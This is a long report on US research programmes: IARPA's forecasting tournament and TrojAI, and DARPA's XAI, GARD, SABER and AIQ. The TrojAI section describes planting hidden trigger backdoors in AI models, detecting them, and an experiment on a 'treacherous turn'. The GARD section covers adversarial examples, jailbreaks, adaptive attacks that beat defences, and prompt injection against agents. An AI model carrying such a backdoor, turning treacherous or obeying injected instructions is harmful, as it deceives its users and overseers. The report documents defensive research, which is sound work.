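The Good Judgment Project ran experiments on its own forecasters, which is why it can say more than that it won. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone, in a team or in a prediction market. At the end of the first year it took the top 2 per cent, 60 people, called them "superforecasters" and put them in five teams of twelve. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report these average Brier scores for the second year:

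| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last.

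Tetlock and colleagues attribute the project's success to four things:

- Recruiting and keeping better forecasters was worth roughly 10 per cent.
- Training was worth about 10 per cent. It took under an hour and taught people, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened before.
- Working in teams or prediction markets was worth roughly another 10 per cent.
- Better ways of combining forecasts added 35 per cent over a simple average.

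These percentages have different baselines, so they can't be added together. The evidence is strongest for training and teamwork, because the project assigned those at random. Superforecasters had more talent, better teammates and a flattering title, and nobody knows how well they would have done without the title. Luck alone doesn't explain their results, because they didn't fall back towards the average the next year the way lucky winners tend to.

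The largest gain came from the arithmetic used to combine forecasts. Each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows, so each tends to stay closer to 50 per cent than someone with all of that knowledge would, and so does their average. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then pushed the combined figure away from 50 per cent. One way to do this is to raise the odds to a power. An average of 70 per cent means odds of 7 to 3, or about 2.33. Raising that to the power of 2.5 gives about 8.3, which is a probability of 89 per cent. Tetlock says this "extremizing" did little for superforecasters, who already shared what they knew, but often made the ordinary crowd almost as accurate as them.

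### What ACE left behind

IARPA's *Organization* says that the agency "does not institutionalize programs", and ACE ended in 2015, but its research agenda continued. IARPA's ForeST programme built directly on ACE and ran SciCast, a tournament on science and technology. IARPA's later Hybrid Forecasting Competition combined people with machines. Its test team also chose the Brier score, according to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), and treated a missing forecast as a guess that every outcome was equally likely. In 2018 IARPA opened a forecasting challenge to the public. Each of these efforts addressed a somewhat different question from ACE, so they look more like sensible follow-ons than an agenda that nobody could stop.

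The project's leaders founded Good Judgment Inc., a company that runs a public forecasting site. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) names two continuing government efforts that use similar techniques, Britain's Cosmic Bazaar and a RAND forecasting initiative that advises the US government.

US intelligence agencies seem to have adopted the method only in part. According to the government case study, analysts often resisted giving numbers that someone could later score. Tetlock said in 2015 that the agencies had recently attached numerical ranges to phrases such as "very unlikely", though he did not credit ACE with the change. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a chapter on the tournaments, still calls quantitative estimates "the exception, not the norm".

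According to a well-known claim, the project beat professional analysts who had access to secret information. Tetlock's evidence was second-hand, from a Washington Post column that relied on classified sources. It concerned one prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, which the project reportedly outperformed by 25 or 30 per cent. Even if the claim is true, a better score did not oblige any agency to change how it wrote its reports.

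At a breakfast event covered by Government Executive, Matheny said that 70 per cent of IARPA's research reached an intelligence agency. He said 50 per cent would be better, because a higher rate meant the problems were too easy. Ranka's much lower estimate for DARPA counted only programmes that had also met their goals. ACE shows that a wide range of outcomes can count as reaching an agency.

### TrojAI

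TrojAI dealt with backdoors in AI models, also called trojans. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model that reads traffic signs might work well until someone puts a certain sticker on a stop sign. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find the backdoor through ordinary testing.

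IARPA announced the programme in 2019, started work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the final account. Reese was the programme manager and his co-authors include both testers and performers, so its verdict on the programme is not independent, although the scores are. NIST ran the tests in rounds:

1. It trained a set of models for some task and planted backdoors in about half of them.
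2. It published some of the models with the answers, so that performers could develop detectors, and kept two further sets secret.
3. Performers sent in their detectors as software packages. NIST ran them on the first secret set, on machines cut off from the internet, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could try again about every twelve hours.
4. It used the second secret set to check whether a team had learned the quirks of the first by submitting repeatedly.

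IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically, so it withheld the secret models from the performers to prevent people from inspecting them by hand, even though sending the models out would have been easier.

| Type of model | Datasets | Models | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | 2020–2024 |
| Smaller language models | 6 | 6,882 | 2021–2023 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 | 2022–2023 |
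| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 | 2022–2024 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by reward) | 4 | 1,912 | 2023–2024 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | 2024 |

The testers deliberately made later rounds harder by publishing fewer example models. Performers had 1,000 to learn from in the first round and 12 in the first round on large language models.

Independent testers can still choose a poor measure. TrojAI first scored each answer as −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the truth. A detector that gave the truth a 10 per cent chance scored 2.3, one that gave it 1 per cent scored 4.6, and one that ruled it out scored infinity. Performers spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned never to give extreme ones, but this did not help them find backdoors. The programme later switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored model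 as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Researchers on a losing ACE team had already recommended this measure over the Brier score.

### What TrojAI found

Two kinds of detector did well. One looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers, which was quick and worked best on small models. The other searched for an input that would trigger the hidden behaviour, which took much more computing but was probably more successful, especially as the models grew.

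Many detectors worked well only in the round they were written for. The testers ran detectors from three image rounds on models from the other rounds, and several that had done well in their own round did badly. One group, which included Purdue and Rutgers, produced detectors that worked better across rounds each time. Detectors often did better on the published models than on the secret ones. But in the round the testers examined most closely, scores on the two secret sets were similar, which suggests that repeated submissions had not revealed the answers.

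Four teams' detectors got a perfect score of 1.0 in the spring 2024 round on large language models. NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, so the testers tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and in the worst case was close to guessing. The same change had made little difference to most detectors in an earlier round on answering questions. A buyer who relied on the perfect scores could have been badly misled, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times may be content with an unreliable backdoor. The testers found this weakness because they had kept models that did not qualify for the round, and had the time and money to examine them.

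Even a clean model can learn a false shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit that shortcut like a planted trigger. A detector that flagged such a model was wrong by NIST's answer key, although the warning could be useful to the model's owner.

In its last year the programme also tested ways to remove backdoors. NIST scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success it eliminated by the share of the model's normal accuracy it preserved. A repair that cut an attack's success from 100 to 10 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. SRI's best method scored 0.97 on image models, against 0.52 for simply pruning parts of the network. But Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved, because a defender can't be sure that nothing remains.

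Reese and colleagues are more pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis" because there are too many possible inputs and triggers to search. The programme tested few such models, none with more than 9 billion parameters, and its last dataset dates from December 2024. They write that it feels as if TrojAI ended too soon, though they say other DARPA and IARPA programmes plan to continue the work. Stopping then was defensible because, by their own account, the older detection methods did not scale to the largest models. A new programme could choose its methods and teams afresh, and NIST's published models would still be available.

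### Outcomes that an outsider can score

Independent testing worked in both programmes because someone outside the research teams could know the right answer. In ACE, forecasts could be checked against what happened, provided that the question named a definite event and a deadline. An outsider can check whether Berlusconi left office by 1 January, but not whether Italian politics became "more unstable". In TrojAI, the testers knew which models had backdoors because they had planted the backdoors themselves.

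This limits what such a programme can study. ACE had to favour questions whose answers would be known within months, and TrojAI's testers could grade detectors only on behaviour they knew how to produce. In one experiment, the testers trained agents in settings that rewarded a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until it can gain by behaving badly. No agent developed one on its own, although the testers could easily plant something similar. A high score on planted examples is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch deception that arose by itself, and alignment researchers have no agreed test for deception of that kind.

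## DARPA's Explainable AI programme and what followed it

DARPA's Explainable AI programme (XAI), which ran from May 2017 to 2021, addressed the problem that the most accurate AI systems, deep neural networks, were also the hardest to understand. A network might label a photograph correctly although nobody, including its designers, could tell how. XAI judged explanations mainly by their effect on the people who read them, because there was no comparable set of correct answers to check them against.

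In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the goal as systems that users can "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". Gunning was the first programme manager, and Aha worked at the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated the teams. Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so an explanation that only made people trust AI more would not have met the goal. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017) lists the questions a user should be able to answer, including when the system fails and how to correct an error.

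### Teams, money and tests

DARPA funded 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to study the psychology of explanation. The 11 teams worked on two military problems. In the first, an intelligence analyst decides which of the items an AI system has flagged in a large collection of images and video deserve attention. In the second, an operator decides which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

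Charles River Analytics, which led one of the teams, had a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification*, a budget paper from February 2018, lists $11.1 million for the whole programme in fiscal year 2017. The 2019 edition gives $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. These figures total about $73 million before the final year.

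The first phase lasted 18 months and the second 30. The Naval Research Laboratory wrote the evaluation framework, but in the first phase each team chose its own test problem and ran its own user study. DARPA planned to switch in 2020 to problems chosen by the government. Until then, the teams had much more control over their tests than TrojAI's performers did.

Each study was meant to compare four conditions: a system with full explanations, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. The teams measured whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did their task better, and knew when to trust it. DARPA did not require a group that saw only the system's confidence in its answer, though later research suggests that this comparison matters a good deal.

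### What the explanations looked like

A saliency map is a heat map laid over an image to show which parts affected the network's answer most. The team led by Raytheon BBN, the successor to the BBN of the speech programme, used a version called Grad-CAM. For a photograph that the network has labelled "bicycle", it works like this:

1. Partway through its calculation, the network has turned the photograph into a set of coarse grids. Each grid, A_k, records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each part of the image.
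2. Grad-CAM works out how much the score for "bicycle" would change if the numbers in a grid rose slightly. The average over the grid is that pattern's weight, α_k.
3. For each position, it multiplies every grid's value by the grid's weight, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero: M(i,j) = max(0, Σ α_k A_k(i,j)).
4. It stretches the result to the size of the photograph and colours the high values.

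Suppose one grid responds to wheels and has a weight of 0.5, and another responds to leaves and has a weight of −0.2. Where the wheel grid's value is 3 and the leaf grid's is 4, the total is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7, and the map is bright. Where there are only leaves, the total is negative and the map stays blank. The user sees a bright patch over the wheels, but can't tell from it whether the network responded to their shape, their colour or the road underneath.

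Other methods produced explanations in sentences. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons, the small units in a network, to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could write "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The University of California, Berkeley, trained additional networks to generate explanations. Gunning and Aha note that an additional network can learn to do this without identifying the features that the original network used. Its sentence might then describe the photograph accurately but give the wrong reason for the label.

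Charles River's system, CAMEL, experimented on an AI agent by changing one thing in the agent's surroundings and recording what the agent did. It built a model of cause and effect from many such trials. For an agent playing the Atari game Amidar, CAMEL was meant to produce explanations like "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would have carried straight on if the enemy had not been there".

### When explanations helped

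By the end of the programme, the teams had run studies with about 12,700 people, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a presentation by Turek, who took over from Gunning as manager. Researchers supervised about 1,900 of the participants, and the rest took part on their own, many online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need them, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. They helped most when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual.

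The value of explanations depends largely on whether they help users catch the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 decisions right, and a user who sees no explanations accepts all 80 and catches 5 of the 20 errors. Together they get 85 right. If explanations help the user catch 10 errors but also lead them to reject 3 correct answers, the total rises to 87. If explanations only make the user more confident in the system, so that they catch just 2 errors, the total falls to 82.

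Charles River's main experiment is a good example of explanations working. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a small StarCraft II game in which a player defends a base with two groups of five marines and may hand one group to an AI helper. The researchers made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds. Under one rule, it stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left corner of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. After studying CAMEL's explanations, players understood the helper better, chose better moments to use it and scored higher. Some used their own marines to lure enemies out of that corner. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations.

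However, the experiment's conditions favoured explanation. The researchers had planted the failures, so they knew each one followed a rule that an explanation could convey. They also gave players a tutorial, had them read explanations aloud and showed them contrasting examples of good and bad play. CAMEL's screen included a plot of the helper's estimate of its own performance, which may account for some of the benefit. An earlier version of the game had been too complicated for anyone to learn the helper's behaviour in the hour available.

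Even with this training, some players rejected correct explanations because no human would fail that way. Others explained the helper's behaviour as they would a person's, for example by saying it was "scared of the big enemies".

Rutgers University and GE Healthcare tried a different approach with chest X-rays. The system selected examples to show radiologists how it recognised a collapsed lung. The radiologists could then predict the system's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The method conveyed how the system behaved, but this result does not show that it improved diagnoses.

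Explanations were also useful to developers. A tool from Carnegie Mellon helped people look for backdoors in models from TrojAI, and in September 2020 a person using it did better than the automated detectors of the time. Berkeley used explanations to check whether a network had relied on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct its answer if it had not. This raised accuracy on one set of bird photographs from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent.

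The least expected result was that some systems had nothing worth explaining. Charles River's agent played Amidar well and seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but the explanations made no sense. After a lot of debugging, the team changed the game slightly, for instance by removing enemies or marking part of the board as already visited, and the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who leaves the room because it's in the script and has no idea what to do in a different play. The failed explanations had at least led the team to discover that the agent was much less capable than they would have judged from its score.

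### Criticism of saliency maps and other explanations

A saliency map can look convincing and still misrepresent the network. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several methods by replacing a trained network's internal numbers with random ones. Some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before, so their maps could not have shown what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed, which rules out one kind of failure but doesn't prove that its maps are useful.

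Criticism also came from inside the programme. David Jensen, a member of Charles River's team, and two colleagues argued in 2019 that researchers should use saliency maps of game-playing agents for exploring ideas, not as explanations. The maps describe pixels, whereas people reason about things such as enemies or clothes. Druce and colleagues explain that drawing conclusions about such things from changes to pixels can mislead. For example, a map that highlights a pedestrian's coat doesn't establish that the system would have missed the same person in a darker one.

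Experiments on users point to a similar problem. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a study on choosing reviewers for scientific papers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful but made significantly worse decisions. A programme measuring only user satisfaction would have judged the explanations successful.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews more such studies and finds that their results are often inconsistent. In one, people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit beyond the system's confidence score. A confidence score is easy to display, so an explanation method that doesn't improve on it is hard to justify as an aid to decisions, though the method might still help a developer find a fault.

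These results are consistent with Turek's report that explanations help in some conditions and hinder in others. They fit less well with the programme's original aim of a general set of tools that would let users manage AI systems. Whether an explanation helps seems to depend on the task, the user and how the AI fails, so developers have to test explanations again for each new use.

### After the funding ended

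DARPA planned from the start for others to continue the work. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it promised a software library that defence or commercial users could refine after the programme ended. The result, XAITK, has a public website. A year after the programme finished, the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) described it in *XAI* (2022), with Turek still named as project lead. This indicates official interest, but it doesn't show that analysts or soldiers used the explanations in their work.

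In the same presentation as the XAI results, Turek asked how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as those in which every option does harm. He proposed comparing an AI system's choices with those of a range of human decision-makers. Like XAI, this approach addressed when to trust a machine, but it no longer relied on the machine explaining itself.

DARPA had already extended the agenda in another direction. Its February 2018 budget paper describes Assured Autonomy, a programme to provide safety guarantees for learning systems, as "an outgrowth" of XAI, although it had its own goal and used different methods. DARPA budgeted $14.7 million for it that fiscal year, before XAI's first formal evaluations in the autumn of 2018, so it can't have been a response to their results. In 2022 DARPA invited proposals for ANSR, another programme on trustworthy AI, which would combine machine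 learning with symbolic reasoning. This resembles XAI's search for more interpretable models, but that alone does not make ANSR a successor.

### Mechanistic interpretability

In AI safety, "interpretability" now usually means mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the calculations inside a network, much as an engineer might reverse-engineer a program. It developed largely at AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and at non-profit research groups. XAI's explanations were for an analyst or operator with a decision to make, whereas mechanistic interpretability is mostly for researchers who want to know what a model has learned, including anything its behaviour in tests does not reveal.

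One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from thousands or millions. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in one of its Claude models that became active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned the feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects. This is stronger evidence than a heat map because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect, as CAMEL did with game-playing agents.

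Later interpretability research has some continuity with XAI. Raytheon BBN's team, which included researchers from MIT, was matching neurons to concepts years before anyone applied sparse autoencoders to large language models. David Bau, who developed this kind of neuron labelling with colleagues at MIT, now leads an interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University. But Gunning and Aha say that methods for linking concepts to parts of a network already existed when DARPA planned the programme. The two lines of work may therefore be similar because they share earlier sources, and crediting DARPA with founding the later field would overstate its role.

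In 2026, researchers can identify many of the concepts a large model represents and trace parts of some of its calculations. They can't yet fully explain how a frontier model reaches its decisions, or rule out harmful aims by inspecting it. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, although no end date forced it to do so.

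### Did the end date matter?

The programme's end date probably mattered little to research on how to understand neural networks. Universities went on developing explanation methods, and AI companies had their own reasons to look inside their models, so the field could continue without DARPA's money, as speech recognition had after 1976. There was also demand from outside the research community. *DARPA XAI Literature Review* (2019), written for the programme, mentions a proposed European rule that would give people a "right to an explanation" of automated decisions.

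DARPA ended XAI on schedule after four years, not because saliency maps or any other method had failed a test, and researchers could go on using the weak methods as well as the good ones. The end date did free DARPA from the problems it had chosen in 2016. Most of the teams had worked on images, video, and agents in games or simulators, and a second programme with the same teams would probably have kept working on those problems while large language models became much more important.

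Losing the user studies may have been more serious. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of 97 papers that tested explanations on people, found that such evaluations were still rather sparse and used hardly any insights from cognitive or social science. XAI had paid for a psychology team, a shared framework and thousands of participants. An AI company has good reason to study its own models, but less reason to pay for tests that compare its explanations with a rival's or with a plain confidence score. DARPA could have kept funding a small evaluation effort without renewing the 11 teams that built the systems.

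## DARPA's GARD programme on robustness to attack and what followed it

DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 to deal with mistakes that someone deliberately causes an AI system to make, whereas XAI tried to help people catch ordinary mistakes.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. A small photograph consists of about 150,000 numbers. If an attacker changes each number by an amount too small to see, and every change pushes the network's answer in the same direction, the total effect can be large. Attackers can also alter the object itself. DARPA cites a case in which a few visual changes to a stop sign caused a self-driving car's software to misread it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, though a human would have easily recognised it.

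### Why DARPA started the programme

By 2019, researchers kept publishing defences that stopped the known attacks, and others soon published attacks that got past them. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), describes the field as "increasingly pessimistic" and mentions theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep networks were inevitable.

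The most promising defence was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the right answer to each altered input. It worked against any attack that kept its changes below a set size. But training was slow, and the protection depended on how the developers measured the size of a change. A model that has learned to withstand a faint change to every pixel can still fail when a sticker changes a few pixels a lot. DARPA wanted defences against broad classes of attack and excluded proposals that dealt only with particular attacks.

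### Theory, defences and tests

Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, planned a 48-month programme starting in December 2019. It had three parts:

- Theory teams looked for the causes of vulnerability and for ways to measure it.
- Defence teams worked on still images and also on sound, video or both. Text was an optional extra.
- An evaluation team built a shared test platform and attacked the defences on it.

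No organisation could both build defences and join the evaluation team, and a separate government evaluator designed the test scenarios. Intel and Georgia Tech led one four-year team, with Intel as the main contractor.

DARPA set targets for two scores. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack with no defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence such as adversarial training, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence. Then:

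Share of lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

Improvement on the existing defence = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent, the existing defence brings it back to 30, and a new one brings it back to 58. The new defence recovers 48 of the 80 percentage points lost, or 0.6 of the lost accuracy. The existing defence recovers 20 points, so the new one's improvement score is 48/20 = 2.4. The new defence would meet the second-phase target for improvement but not the one for recovery.

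| Target | Phase 1 (12 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost accuracy recovered | Over 0.3 | Over 0.7 | Over 0.95 |
| Improvement, images | Over 1.3 | Over 2 | Over 3 |
| Improvement, sound and video | Over 1.3 | Over 10 | Over 100 |

The improvement targets were flawed because a team could miss them if the existing defence was already good. Even a perfect defence recovers only the accuracy lost to the attack, so it can score 100 only if the existing defence recovers 1 per cent or less of that loss. If the existing defence for images already recovered half the lost accuracy, a perfect new one would score 2 and miss the final target of 3.

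GARD used only published attacks and did not allow its teams to develop new ones for their research. The evaluation team could add attacks as they appeared and adapt them to its scenarios. But a real attacker can study a defence and design an attack to beat it, so a good score against published attacks was weaker evidence of robustness than it looked.

### Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

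The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a free software library that IBM developed before GARD began. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), it works with the most popular machine-learning software and lets developers combine several defences. It gives researchers ready-made attacks, defences, detectors and measures of robustness.

Armory, the test platform, runs attacks from ART against a defence in a fixed scenario and records the results so that others can reproduce them. Researchers can then change the scenario to see whether the defence still works. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced GARD's public tools, which also include a dataset for testing defences against physical patches.

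Bruce Draper, who was managing GARD by 2021, compared this openness to cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them. He had seen researchers believe that a defence would work against many attacks, and then find that a minor variation defeated it. Google therefore supplied a set of "test dummies", which were defences with known faults that researchers could practise finding (DARPA, 2021).

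### How far GARD got towards guarantees

Neither DARPA's programme page nor its officials' account of GARD's end reports the programme's scores against its targets. Matt Turek, who had managed XAI and was by then deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said in March 2024 that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" (DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024)). A defence can be better than all the others and still fail much of the time.

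Results from the wider field give some idea of what was possible. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 published defences with attacks designed for each, and got past all of them. Adversarial training held up better. On a standard set of small photographs, an undefended model gets about 95 per cent right without an attack and almost none under strong attacks that make tiny changes. Under such attacks, the 2017 version of adversarial training got about 45 per cent right, and Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 per cent in 2024. By GARD's formulas, the 2024 model recovers about 0.78 of the lost accuracy, enough for the second phase, but its improvement score of about 1.6 is enough only for the first. GARD's scenarios used larger images and physical objects, so this comparison probably overstates how well the model would have done in GARD.

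Some methods do come with a proof that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. In 2019 a method from Jeremy Cohen and colleagues answered correctly, with such a proof, on 49 per cent of images in a large standard test, and Carlini and colleagues raised the figure to 71 per cent in 2022. This was progress, but the proofs covered only tiny changes, equivalent to shifting one colour in one pixel by half its range, and a sticker on a stop sign makes a far larger change.

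*A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) similarly reports that most defences in the field are quickly broken, and that models with adversarial training or proofs of robustness lose considerable accuracy on ordinary inputs. When GARD ended, no one had achieved the guaranteed robustness to deception that the programme was named for.

### Language models changed the problem

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about three years after GARD's planned start, and attackers could soon target language models with "jailbreaks", prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tried the main defences from image research against jailbreaks.

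Much of the earlier work had assumed that an attacker must keep changes too small for people to notice. Most prompts reach a language model without anyone checking them, so an attacker has little reason to hide anything. But text is harder to adjust gradually than pixels are, and the automated attacks of the time needed 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. Jain and colleagues suggested that tests limit the attacker's computing budget instead of the size of the change. They argued that the standard assumptions had kept researchers working on questions that had "outlived their usefulness".

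The defences also ranked differently for language models than for images. A simple filter for improbable text caught almost every automated attack on five models because the attacks contained gibberish. It also rejected 6 to 9 per cent of ordinary requests on average. Adversarial training, the best defence for images, hardly helped. Generating automated attacks during training took too much computation, so the researchers trained on harmful prompts written by people instead, and the automated attacks still succeeded about 95 per cent of the time.

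They warned that attacks on text might improve quickly, and the attacks did. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defences for language models. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12, although most of the papers introducing the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

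In 2026 much of this research concerns AI agents, which read web pages and databases and then act. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, a technique called prompt injection. *CausalArmor* (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro against an attacker who could read the conversation and tamper with the database:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
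| None | 89% | 74% |
| PiGuard, an existing filter | 6% | 55% |
| CausalArmor | 4% | 71% |

CausalArmor's numbers look good, but they come from its developers, and other defences have had similar scores before someone designed an attack for them. *WARD* (2026) accounts for this risk by training a guard for web agents against an attacker that keeps rewriting its prompts to get past the guard. It does this because training on a fixed set of attacks was not enough, a weakness DARPA had complained of in 2019.

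### Who took over the tools

DARPA asked for $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was finishing. It gave some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for the armed services.

ART also had a home outside government, because IBM had donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software (*Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator*, 2022). DARPA's *GARD* page still directs researchers to Armory's public code. Public code can remain available after a programme ends, but a test platform also needs someone to keep adding attacks, because a defence that withstands the attacks of 2023 may fail against newer ones.

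### SABER

In March 2025 DARPA launched SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a 24-month programme under Nathaniel Bastian, an army lieutenant colonel. GARD had built defences and excluded military systems, whereas SABER funds a "red team", which plays the enemy, to attack self-driving ground vehicles and then drones in field exercises. DARPA's reason is that researchers have mostly shown these attacks under controlled conditions, so nobody knows how dangerous they would be in battle.

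DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that SABER "is not interested in defense" and excludes language models. The programme may also give less weight to proofs than to attacks that work in the field. The red team will share its findings with the people who run the vehicles, but making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme.

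Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the red team's score as:

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

For the ground vehicle, P is its speed under attack divided by its normal speed. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. DARPA wants the score, R, to rise by 40 per cent over each nine-month exercise. A team can meet this target by making an attack quicker and cheaper to prepare, without making it more damaging. Suppose P has half the weight and T and C a quarter each. An attack that halves the vehicle's speed, with T and C both at 1, scores 1/0.75, or about 1.33. If the team then halves T and C but slows the vehicle no further, the score rises to 2, an improvement of 50 per cent.

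DARPA had planned to start in November 2025, but the first known contracts date from February 2026. BAE Systems won $3.9 million, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), under a contract that runs until the end of January 2028 (HigherGov). Lockheed Martin won $4.7 million, according to BidPulsar. Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026.

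Outsiders will probably learn less from SABER than they did from GARD. People need a security clearance to take part in the exercises, and DARPA must approve anything the teams publish. These restrictions are understandable for attacks on military vehicles, but they remove the advantage Draper saw in letting anyone test a defence.

### AI Quantified

DARPA resumed its search for guarantees with AI Quantified (AIQ), under Patrick Shafto. The call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), seeks mathematical methods that predict what a generative AI model can and can't do. The work covers three levels: single problems, classes of problems, and the choice of a model design for a given class. The programme has two 18-month phases. As in GARD, no organisation can both develop the methods and evaluate them.

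At the first level, a prediction must come within 5 per cent of the test result. A method passes if it predicts that a model will get 80 per cent of some problems right and the model gets 78, or if it predicts 30 per cent and the model gets 31. GARD's guarantee would have meant that a model kept working under attack, whereas AIQ's would let a buyer know how well a model works, even if it works badly. AIQ's aim is more modest and probably more achievable. But accurate predictions for ordinary problems are little help in judging how a model will fare against an attacker, who looks for the rare input on which it fails.

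AIQ's mathematics also has to account for changes in how a question is worded. According to DARPA's *AIQ* page, current tests resemble quizzes for people, and a model may answer differently when someone rephrases the question.

### A fresh start or a continuation?

SABER looks more like a new programme than a continuation of GARD. It has a different research question, a different measure of success and a new manager. None of its three known contractors is among the organisations that DARPA and Intel named for GARD, nor is SRI, which won an AIQ contract in May 2025 (SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025)). These names cover only some of the teams, so others may have worked on more than one of the programmes.

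SABER has some continuity with GARD. One of its intended users is the Pentagon's operational test office, which in DOT&E's *GARD* (2022) listed GARD among the projects it followed. SABER also stays with the older kind of model that GARD studied, a network that recognises or classifies what its sensors detect. That could be a sign of lock-in, but Bastian gave a present-day reason in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. He said that industry was already testing language models and was neglecting the older systems that the armed services put on vehicles.

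AIQ applies GARD's ambition to a new kind of model but promises a narrower result. GARD's central task was to find general defences, and neither programme took this up for language models. AI companies have a strong commercial reason to do that work, so DARPA may have been right to leave it to them.

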